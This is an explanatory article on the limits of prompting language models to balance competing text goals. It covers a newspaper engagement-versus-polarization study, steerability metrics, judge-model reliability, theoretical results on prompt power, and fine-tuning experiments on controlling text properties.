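# The limits of prompting a language model to balance competing goals

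## What it means to ask a model for a trade-off

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. People ask general-purpose models such as ChatGPT to draft and rewrite text, and they often want the result to serve two conflicting goals. For example, an advertiser may want copy that grabs attention and still sounds like the brand, and an editor may want a news story that keeps people reading without making them more politically divided. The easiest way to ask for a balance is to write it into the prompt.

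In *The New York Times*, more engaging articles also tend to be more polarizing. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) asked ChatGPT to rewrite articles from the newspaper with "approximately 30% emphasis on engagement and 70% on reducing polarization". Changing the split to 50/50 or 70/30 made no statistically significant difference to the rewrites' scores.

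Requests of this kind vary in strictness. The least strict gives only a direction, such as "more engaging", and any change in that direction satisfies it.

A request for a degree of change, such as "slightly more formal", is harder, because it has no right answer until someone defines how much counts as slight. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) scored each text property from 0 to 1 and used "slightly" to request changes below 0.2 and "much" to request changes above 0.5. They expected this wording alone to cause some error, since a model may take those words to mean different amounts.

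Recent models are inconsistent at following instructions about degree. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had models answer 98 scientific questions in five versions each, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them on jargon, raised the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions. Five texts in random order would do that once in 120 tries, so the instruction clearly had an effect, but an unreliable one. Between the two most expert versions, the model raised jargon for 55% of the questions, little better than chance. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for methods that steer a model while it is in use. Adding a broad concept is usually easy, but asking for a particular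 manner of expression tends to make the text less fluent or the model worse at following its other instructions.

A ratio between competing objectives is the hardest of the three. "30% engagement, 70% neutrality" describes how much of one goal the editor would give up to get more of the other, not a property of the finished text. To act on it, a model needs some estimate of which gains and losses are possible for the article at hand.

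### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield different text. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Engineers also call parameters "weights", but they are unrelated to the trade-off weights defined below. Cheng and colleagues write π(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces text y given input x.

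Prompting means changing the input x and leaving θ alone. This includes writing a system prompt, a kind of prompt that matters especially to organisations. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's messages. It lasts through the whole conversation and, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) explains, takes precedence over what the user types. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example of a system instruction to avoid content about real public figures, followed by a user who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. A model that respects the priority should refuse. A newspaper could put its 30/70 instruction in a system prompt to apply it to every article.

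### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters, and therefore its response to every prompt. Developers do a good deal of it before releasing a chat model to the public. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training on enormous amounts of text, produces a "base model" that only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the name, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. An off-the-shelf model is one that a customer uses as the developer supplies it, with fine-tuning already done and no training added.

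A customer who wants to go further can start with supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects prompts and the desired answers, such as original articles and livelier versions of them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely.

Often nobody can write the ideal answer, but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair records one such choice as a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. A trainer can use many pairs to build a reward model, which gives any answer a number called its reward score. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't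 change these probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Trainers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts far from its starting version, because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing it too hard can make the writing worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative that takes less compute. It adjusts the parameters using the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

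Training appeals to organisations because it can make better use of their own data. Cheng and colleagues say that one drawback of prompting is that it cannot make full use of a firm's historical records, whereas training can draw on thousands of past articles.

### Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

An objective is a goal for the text, measured by a score. A trade-off weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts relative to the others, and the weights sum to 1. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a weighted sum, which combines the objectives into a single number to maximize.

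Suppose an editor has four rewrites of one article, each scored out of 10 for engagement and for neutrality. The last three columns give weighted sums of the two scores, with the weight on engagement listed first.

| Draft | Engagement | Neutrality | 30/70 | 50/50 | 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

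The drafts can be plotted on a chart with engagement on the horizontal axis and neutrality on the vertical axis. Draft A is at the lower right, C is at the upper left, and B is above the straight line between them. Draft D lies below the curve that joins the other three, and nobody should choose it because B is better on both objectives. A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The weights on engagement and neutrality select a point on the front, which is C at 30/70, B at 50/50 and A at 70/30.

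If draft B had scored 6 and 6, it would still be on the front, because neither A nor C beats it on both objectives, but no pair of weights would make it the only winner. Weighted sums can reach every point on the front only when the front bulges outward, which Cheng and colleagues assume it does in their setting.

The meaning of a weight also depends on the scales of the scores. If the editor scored neutrality out of 100 and left engagement out of 10, draft C would win at all three settings. A prompt that mentions 30% and 70% normally gives no scales, so a model could respond sensibly and still settle on a different balance from the one the editor had in mind.

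Training can build a trade-off into a model. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Cheng and colleagues applied to news, trains a model on preference pairs for each objective and combines the objectives using fixed weights, so changing the weights requires a new training run. A single weight-conditioned model can handle different weights without retraining because it is trained to follow the weights given in its input.

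### What would count as success

Steerability is how closely a model's output matches users' stated goals, across the whole range of goals. For a trade-off, it involves four things.

The output should change when the weights given to the goals change. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) tests this for single qualities such as enthusiasm, with a control that runs from 1 to 7. A judge model (a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models) rates the text at each setting. The slope of the rating against the setting measures how much the text responds to the control, and a slope of zero would mean the control has no effect.

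The output should also change by the right amount and without side effects, which are unrequested changes in other properties of the text. Going too far or not far enough in the requested direction is miscalibration. Chang and colleagues separate these two errors geometrically. Suppose a user wants a text raised from 0.2 to 0.6 in reading difficulty, with formality held at 0.5, and the model returns a text at 0.5 for difficulty and 0.8 for formality. The change in difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The text moved a straight-line distance of about 0.42 overall and 0.3 in formality, so the side-effect measure, which they call orthogonality, is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71. Both measures are zero for a perfect rewrite. They should be read together, because a model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects but also makes none of the requested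 change.

Finally, the result should be repeatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that general-purpose systems still produce inconsistent outputs from identical or similar inputs. This matters to an editor, who publishes individual articles, because the average over a thousand articles can match the requested weights exactly while the individual articles vary widely.

### How researchers measure it

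The simplest measures are rule-based formulas that count features of a text. Chang and colleagues used four: a reading-grade formula, a formality index based on parts of speech, a measure of vocabulary variety and a word count. Such formulas give the same answer every time and anyone can check them, so a bad result can be attributed to the model rather than the measure. But no simple formula captures style, let alone engagement or slant. The formulas can also mislead about the qualities they are meant to measure. Panigrahi and August cite several studies that found Flesch-Kincaid scores, the best-known readability measure, to be an unreliable guide to complexity, and they observed texts that grew longer because the model was explaining things more simply.

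Judge models can score almost anything that a person can describe. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate 13,508 articles from 1 to 10. On a subset of about 1,000, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for polarization and 0.65 for engagement. These correlations are decent, but the model's rating and the human rating can still differ a good deal on any one article.

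*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the fullest check on language models as judges. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including the leading ones of April 2026. On a common benchmark of paired answers, the models' raw agreement with people was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than their agreement corrected for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on the corrected measure, matched human verdicts 85% of the time but scored only 0.51 on that measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

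A judge can be consistent and still be biased. One that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B came worryingly close, giving nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs while favouring one position in about 69% of comparisons. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that models tend to rate the output of their own family higher. This is a reason to use another company's model as the judge, as Cheng and colleagues did when they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the ChatGPT rewrites. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also calls a preference for long answers a persistent problem, but Norman and colleagues found almost none in any of their 21 judges, at least under the single set of instructions they used.

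Human raters are the usual standard for checking judge models, but they disagree with each other. Cheng and colleagues put agreement between people at about 70% in most labelling tasks and conclude that their judge model does about as well as a person. The comparison is loose because it sets an agreement rate against a correlation. Human raters are also slow and expensive, and a subscriber might not finish an article that a paid rater found engaging.

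Measuring real behaviour avoids that last problem. A publisher can record whether readers click on an article, read it to the end, share it or comment on it, and its revenue depends on these outcomes. But the figures arrive only after publication, and headlines, placement and the day's other news also affect them, so isolating the effect of the wording takes a randomized experiment. Clicks also provide a fair amount of information about engagement but very little about whether an article has become more slanted.

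## Formal arguments: what a prompt can and cannot fix in an unchanged model

A trainer can fine-tune a model toward a particular trade-off by supplying the scores and the weights, whereas a prompt supplies only words, and the model's response to them depends on its earlier training. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that "70% engagement, 30% neutrality" will produce the balance it describes. Some proofs show that a suitable prompt can make a fixed model compute almost any function. They are consistent with this doubt because most of them concern specially built models or prompts that nobody could write in ordinary language.

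### The distribution that fine-tuning aims for

Suppose a trainer maximizes the average weighted sum of scores, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which grows as the new model π moves away from the starting model π_ref. Exactly one distribution is best:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(w·r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

- x is the input, such as an article with a request to rewrite it, and y is a possible output.
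- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to y.
- r(x,y) is the list of scores for y, w is the list of trade-off weights, and w·r is the weighted sum, for example 0.7 × engagement + 0.3 × neutrality.
- β is a positive number. A small β lets the scores dominate, and a large one keeps the result close to the reference model.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

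Substituting the formula into the quantity the trainer is maximizing gives a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π_w. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π_w is the best distribution.

The formula "tilts" the reference distribution by multiplying each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted sum. A text with zero probability stays at zero, so ideal training would add no new texts and would only shift probability toward existing texts with higher weighted sums. MODPO uses preference pairs to approach the same distribution. Real training only approximates it.

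A prompt leaves π_ref alone and adds some wording, p, to the input. For an idealized model that assigns consistent probabilities to instructions and texts together, Bayes' rule gives the effect:

π_ref(y|x,p) = π_ref(y|x) × π_ref(p|x,y) / π_ref(p|x)

So the prompt also tilts the distribution, but the factor for each text is now how strongly the model already associates the prompt's wording with it. To match fine-tuning, that association would have to rise exponentially with the weighted sum of the newspaper's own scores. Ordinary training gives no particular reason to expect this. The model has probably seen few articles labelled "70% engagement", and the newspaper may have invented its score after the training ended. Training a chat model to follow instructions helps in general, but it doesn't necessarily tie "70%" to any score.

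### Three drafts and their scores

Here are three possible rewrites of an article, with an improved version of draft B in the last row. The weight on engagement comes first in each pair.

| Draft | Engagement | Neutrality | 70/30 | 50/50 | 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| B, improved | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

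Among the original three, A scores highest at 70/30, B at 50/50 and C at 30/70. If the reference model finds all three equally likely and β is 1, the tilted distribution at 70/30 gives A 57%, B 35% and C 8%. For a prompt to do the same, the model would have to associate the prompt's wording with A about 1.65 times as strongly as with B. The result also depends on the reference model's starting probabilities. If it gave A only a 1% chance and split the rest evenly between B and C, tilting would raise A to just under 3%, and B would get 80%.

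If the improved version replaces B, it wins at all three settings, and at any engagement weight between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that returned it every time would be giving the best answer each time. So the finding that ChatGPT's rewrites of newspaper articles scored about the same at 30/70, 50/50 and 70/30 doesn't by itself prove that the model failed. Showing that would require finding rewrites with a higher weighted sum at the stated weights.

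But averages over many texts are more informative than a single draft. With β at 1, the tilted distribution gives the improved B a 59% probability at both 70/30 and 30/70. Most of the remaining probability goes to A at 70/30 and to C at 30/70, so average engagement falls from 8.2 to 6.6. For the average to stay flat, β would have to be small and nearly every article would need a draft like the improved B.

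The choice of scales can change the winner too, as it did when the editor marked neutrality out of 100. Even if the neutrality scores of the original three drafts are only doubled, B wins at 70/30 with 8.5, against 8.1 for A and 7.6 for C. Doubling them changes the ranking in the same way as lowering the engagement weight from 0.70 to about 0.54. The editor would have to ask for roughly 82/18 to get the old balance back.

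A percentage therefore has no meaning until someone defines the scales, which a trainer must do to fine-tune the model. An editor could describe the scales in a prompt, but the model would still have to estimate where its own draft falls on them.

### Proofs that prompts are extremely powerful

The opposing theory mostly concerns soft prompts and prefix-tuning, which a person can't use by typing into a chatbot. A model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. With a soft prompt, an optimization algorithm chooses the vectors directly, and they need not correspond to any words. Prefix-tuning inserts chosen vectors at every layer of the network. Both methods leave the model's parameters unchanged.

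In an early result, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) showed that for any desired precision, there is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly. The construction lists the possible functions in advance, and greater precision requires a deeper network.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) removes that requirement. In its construction, the same parameters work for every function and every level of precision, and greater precision requires only a longer prefix. The construction relies on attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token in a transformer draws on every other token. The prefix works like a table of sample values of the target function, and the input draws mostly on the entries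 closest to it. A single attention head (one unit of this mechanism) is enough for any smooth function on a sphere, in any number of dimensions. Functions that map whole sequences to whole sequences need a network whose depth is proportional to the sequence length.

*Ask, and it shall be given* concludes more broadly that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function with the right prompt. If the trade-off formula is computable, some prompt would make that transformer compute it.

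However, these results are about transformers designed for the proof. The analysis ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic and standard components such as normalization layers, as Petrov says in *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2024 work. Whether models trained on internet text have the property is still an open question. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also points out that the earlier universality proofs use synthetic transformers with parameters chosen to suit prompting. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only short prompts, but only after replacing one of the network's standard mathematical functions with a special one.

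Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network with random parameters can approximate a very broad class of functions without training, given the right soft prompt. The result shows that universality has little to do with understanding instructions, since a random network cannot interpret a word like "engagement". All the information about the function is in the soft prompt, which someone has to calculate from the function itself. To do that, an editor would already need a precise mathematical description of the rewriting they wanted.

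### What prompts fail to teach

Before proving how powerful prefixes are, Petrov and the same co-authors had found a restriction on them. A prefix takes a share of an attention head's attention and scales down the rest by the same factor. If a head divides its attention 60/30/10 among three words of an article and the prefix takes half, the words get 30/15/5, so their order of importance doesn't change. The prefix also shifts the head's output, but only in directions that don't depend on the article. Fine-tuning can rearrange the attention completely. The restriction applies within a layer, and the shift can have complicated effects in later layers. The universality proof avoids the restriction by relying on how the input attends to the prefix.

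Petrov describes several experiments on small transformers that show this difference in practice. One model learned to sort numbers in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. A second model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. A prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine sorting and adding one with 93% accuracy. But a prefix for a new task, counting how often each number occurred, gave only 1%. Another model with the same training reached 92% on the counting task after fine-tuning that changed only as many values as a prefix would contain.

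These are toy models, and Petrov does not settle how far the limits apply to large ones, but the pattern fits the argument from tilted distributions. Prompting works well for calling up and combining abilities that the model already has, so an editor needs to know whether acting on a numerical trade-off is one of them.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe when a prompt can steer a model to a desired task in an ideal case. They treat the model as a predictor that has seen text from many sources, or tasks, and constantly infers which one the current text comes from, using the prompt as extra evidence. If the desired task is in the training data, some sequence of ordinary tokens will narrow the inference down to it, although the sequence may have to be long. Prompting can fail if the task is substantially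 unlike anything in training, or if the target is a mixture of several tasks.

The Google DeepMind team tested this with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then tried to adapt them to a coin with a chance of 0.2. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, but an exhaustive search found no sequence of six ordinary tokens that did as well. In a harder version, each sequence came from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, with equal probability. No prompt reached the optimum, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but fine-tuning did. Prompting failed because evidence about a coin narrows the ideal predictor's estimate to a single value. No series of flips can make that predictor assign probability only to 0.2 and 0.8.

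A 70/30 trade-off is closer to the single coin than to the mixture, which is somewhat encouraging. Genewein and colleagues also don't count a coin as new just because its exact value never came up in training. By analogy, a model that had learned how outputs should vary with weights might handle a weight it had never seen, but it would first have to learn that relationship for scores like the editor's. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new for the largest models, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the training data contain.

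### The difficulty of finding a good prompt

Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it can be computationally hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made of ordinary tokens for a transformer with fixed parameters. They defined a task as a list of inputs with the exact answers required, and counted a prompt as successful if the model gives those answers a high enough probability. They proved that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

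They also found limits related to length. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later parts of the answer. There are also fewer short prompts than long answers, so short prompts cannot produce every long answer. If the prompt is far too long, the input has little effect, and the model tends to give the same answer to all inputs with the same length and last token. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. Yu and colleagues explain that these results don't contradict the universality proofs, because those proofs allow soft prompts or specially constructed transformers.

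This result may matter less to an editor, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and the definition of success is very strict. An editor doesn't need one exact text, since many different rewrites might strike the right balance.

Another of their theorems, which is more directly useful, concerns how well a prompt's success rate on a set of examples predicts its success rate on new ones. For the guarantee to cover every possible prompt of a given length, the number of examples must grow in proportion to that length. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula requires about 890,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. The number is so large because the guarantee must hold even if someone tries a huge number of prompts and keeps the one that happens to fit the examples. If the editor settles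 on a prompt first and then tests it on fresh articles, a standard statistical bound requires only about 185 articles. So it is much better to hold back some articles for a final test than to report the score on the articles used for tuning.

Other work confirms that good prompts can be hard to recognize. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict sequences of two symbols, a setting small enough for exhaustive search. They still had trouble reliably identifying the best prompts, some of which looked unintuitive. Giving the model examples of the desired task, a common technique, was sometimes surprisingly far from optimal.

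*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports a more optimistic result about what prompts can achieve. It searched for short prompts that would make a model continue a passage of Wikipedia text with the correct next token. In more than 97% of cases, a prompt of at most ten tokens worked. But a single token is a much easier target than an article with a particular balance of qualities, and a prompt found by search may look nothing like a request.

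### GenCtrl: measuring what a prompt can control

Researchers can measure what a particular way of prompting does, instead of proving what some prompt could do. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for this based on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. The lead author, Emily Cheng, is not the Cheng of the newspaper study.

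They treat a conversation as a control system. The starting state is the opening of the conversation, the control inputs are the user's messages, and the model produces a new text at each turn. A scorer converts each text into a measurement, such as formality from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains every measurement that some allowed input can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the measurements reachable from all openings. In practice, they use a version that requires only at least 90% of openings.

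Because a language model is too complicated to analyse directly, the method relies on sampling. It divides the scale into N bins and counts a bin as reachable if at least a share p of the sampled outputs would land there. To find all such bins with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least the larger of N and log(δ/N) / log(1 − p). For ten levels of formality, with δ and p both 0.05, that is 104 conversations from each opening. In a check on one model, about 40 were enough. A second theorem gives the number of openings to sample. The estimated controllable set is the overlap of the reachable sets from those openings.

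The guarantees apply to any model that people can query, because they don't rely on how the model works. But they do depend on the prompts, the openings and the scorer. If a level of formality is missing from the result, that means this way of asking rarely or never produces it, though a better prompt might.

The main experiment tested whether three small open models from 2025 could write a story with a requested percentage of formality in a conversation of up to five turns. After each attempt, the model received an automatic reply with the requested and measured values and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the first message, none of the models was fully controllable, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.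 The first two models also did better with five examples and a single attempt than with five attempts and feedback but no examples, while the opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B.

Qwen3-4B was the most accurate, with a typical error of 0.09 after five examples and five turns. Asked for 25.65% formality, it wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", a close copy of the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired". That scored 12.27%, and its second attempt, after feedback, scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it first wrote text that scored 99.72%. Four rounds of feedback barely changed the score, and it ended by repeating an earlier sentence. The models often overshot in this way, even though the feedback gave the exact error. Examples seem to help more by giving the model text to imitate near the requested value than by teaching it the scale.

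*GenCtrl* also compares Qwen models of different sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples. (These conversations had five turns according to the paper's text, but one according to a caption.) Larger models could reach more of the scale and followed the request more closely, with the greatest gains among the smallest models. The 14-billion-parameter model's texts became more formal as the requested formality rose, but its average error was still about 0.25. A model that always wrote at exactly 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25, and texts of random formality would have one of 0.33. The experiment doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable, would do.

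Success on one property did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B could reach the whole range of formality but only 7% of the requested range of average word lengths, and on the word-length task it often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Gemma3-4B reached 61% of the word-length range but was not fully controllable on the apparently trivial task of producing an odd or even number.

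A controllable model may still not do what the user asks. In a test of image generators, two models could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. Similarly, a newspaper's model might be able to produce a full range of balances between engagement and neutrality, but not produce the right one when the prompt specifies a 70/30 weighting.

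The formality experiment involved only one property, and the number of conversations needed rises quickly as properties are added. Ten levels each of engagement and neutrality make 100 combinations. These can't all have a 5% share of the outputs, so p has to fall to 1% or less, and the formula then requires at least 757 conversations per opening instead of 104. In practice some combinations never occur, which reduces the number of bins, but the team acknowledge that they still can't get precise estimates for several independent properties. They suggest using coarser categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

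## Laboratory tests of setting two or more text properties at once

An editor who wants an article made livelier but kept neutral is asking a model to change one property of the text and keep another the same. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of request with properties that are easier to score, such as reading difficulty, formality and humour. Models usually change a property in the requested direction, but they are less accurate about how much to change it and worst at leaving other properties unchanged.

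### Requests as points in a space

Chang and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They gave each text four scores, which place it at a point in a four-dimensional space. Each request has a starting point z₀ (the original text's scores) and a target z* (the scores the user wants). The model's rewrite has scores ẑ, and the steering error is the straight-line distance from ẑ to z*.

As before, miscalibration is the part of this error along the line from z₀ to z*, divided by the length of the requested change, ‖z* − z₀‖. The side-effect measure is the part perpendicular to that line, divided by the length of the actual change, ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

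Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for formality, and a user wants it harder but less formal, at 0.7 and 0.3. The requested change is +0.4 and −0.3, which has a length of 0.5. The model returns a text at 0.7 and 0.7. Difficulty is right, but formality rose by 0.1 instead of falling by 0.3, so the steering error is 0.4. This error has a component of 0.24 along the direction of the requested change and a component of 0.32 at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first component divided by the length of the requested change, 0.24 / 0.5, or 0.48. The side-effect measure is the second component divided by the distance the text actually moved, 0.32 / 0.41, or 0.78.

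The side-effect measure rises when an unrequested property changes, and also when the requested properties change in the wrong proportions, as they do here. This makes it especially relevant to trade-offs, which are requests for a particular proportion.

The four scores come from formulas:

- Reading difficulty is a US school grade, equal to 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.
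- Formality is 50, plus half the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, minus half the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Vocabulary variety is the average number of words a text runs before repetition pushes its share of distinct words below a threshold, usually 0.72.
- Length is the number of words.

The team scaled each property so that 0 and 1 marked the ends of the range covering the middle 95% of 8,303 sample texts. For reading difficulty, that range runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, so a difference of 0.1 is about one school grade. For length, it runs from 78 to 1,509 words, so a difference of 0.1 is about 143 words.

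The team picked 64 sample texts from a set of news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries, and gave each 32 targets, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request changed three of the properties by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. The team spread the targets evenly over the possible combinations, because ordinary chat logs contain many requests for longer, more formal text but few for shorter, more formal text. The standard prompt named the three changes and told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Since "slightly" and "much" are vague, the team grouped the scores into bands matching those words before calculating the errors.

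### How far the models missed

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024, had a median steering error of 0.452. The model clearly responded to the requests, but its error was only about 41% lower than the 0.770 that results from choosing the levels at random. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did slightly better, at 0.429. The other models included earlier GPT and Llama versions, Qwen3 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

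Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Side effects hardly improved with size, and even the best median, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718. This measure is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so that model's typical rewrite was about 46 degrees from the requested direction.

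### Properties that move together

Many of the side effects occur because models tend to change certain properties together. When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for a text that was harder to read but didn't mention formality, the model tended to make the text more formal too. The formula for difficulty uses the length of words and sentences, and the formula for formality uses parts of speech, so a text can score as harder to read without scoring as more formal.

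Because of the association, prompts that asked for difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions had a higher median steering error (0.535) than prompts that asked for them to move in the same direction (0.404). Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. It may also be hard to make a news article more engaging and less polarizing, because engagement and polarization tend to rise together in *The New York Times*.

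A small check suggests that Llama-3.1-8B adds associations of its own, rather than only preserving those already in the texts. The team analysed the model's rewrites and removed the effects of the original text and the instructions. Many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign from those in the original texts.

Similar problems occur with the style words that developers put in system prompts. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) covers 13 of them, such as "friendly" and "professional", in eight models. Asking for one style systematically changed others, apparently because the same words and content express several styles at once. A chatty greeting, for example, makes an answer both friendlier and less formal. The paper compares prompting, steering the model's internal activity, supervised fine-tuning and DPO as remedies. All four often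 moved the affected styles back in the right direction but commonly weakened the style that the prompt had asked for, so even fine-tuning doesn't automatically let developers change one style without affecting others.

*APM* (2026) includes a statistical analysis of which attributes vary together in models' answers. "Enthusiastic" and "colloquial" fell at one end of a single dimension, and "neutral", "dry" and "formal" at the other. "Neutral" presumably refers to tone here, not politics, but a prompt for livelier prose could still easily produce enthusiastic wording that makes a news article sound less neutral.

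### Better prompts, more attempts and training

Chang and colleagues first tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B's results by changing the prompt. They added concrete suggestions, such as combining short sentences or using fewer contractions, had the model propose edits before rewriting, and stated the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding the suggestions and dropping the instruction to change nothing else reduced miscalibration the most. This cut the median from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the 70-billion-parameter version with the standard prompt. But side effects remained severe with every prompt, and the numerical scale helped only slightly.

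The next method was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, the median error of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.404, better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of versions cut the error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Fine-tuning should help here, because it can make those rewrites more likely.

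The team then trained the same model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They simplified the task to two properties, difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The table gives average results for 1,024 requests on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
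|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training a model on the full steering error cut that error by 60%, and one attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the untrained one. The average side-effect measure rose slightly. That comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one returned 13% of the texts word for word, which counts as having no side effects, and the trained model never did this. The trained model made much larger changes with roughly the same proportion of side effects.

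The last two rows show why a trainer has to penalize both kinds of error. When the team penalized only miscalibration, side effects more than doubled. When they penalized only side effects, miscalibration was worse than before training.

Chang and colleagues also argue that training helped the model control the two properties independently. Before training, the side-effect measure averaged 0.330 when a request moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions and 0.216 when it moved them in the same direction. After training, the averages were 0.317 and 0.322. The gap closed mostly because results for same-direction requests got worse, which is weak evidence that training separated the properties. However, the untrained model's habit of copying may also have lowered its averages.

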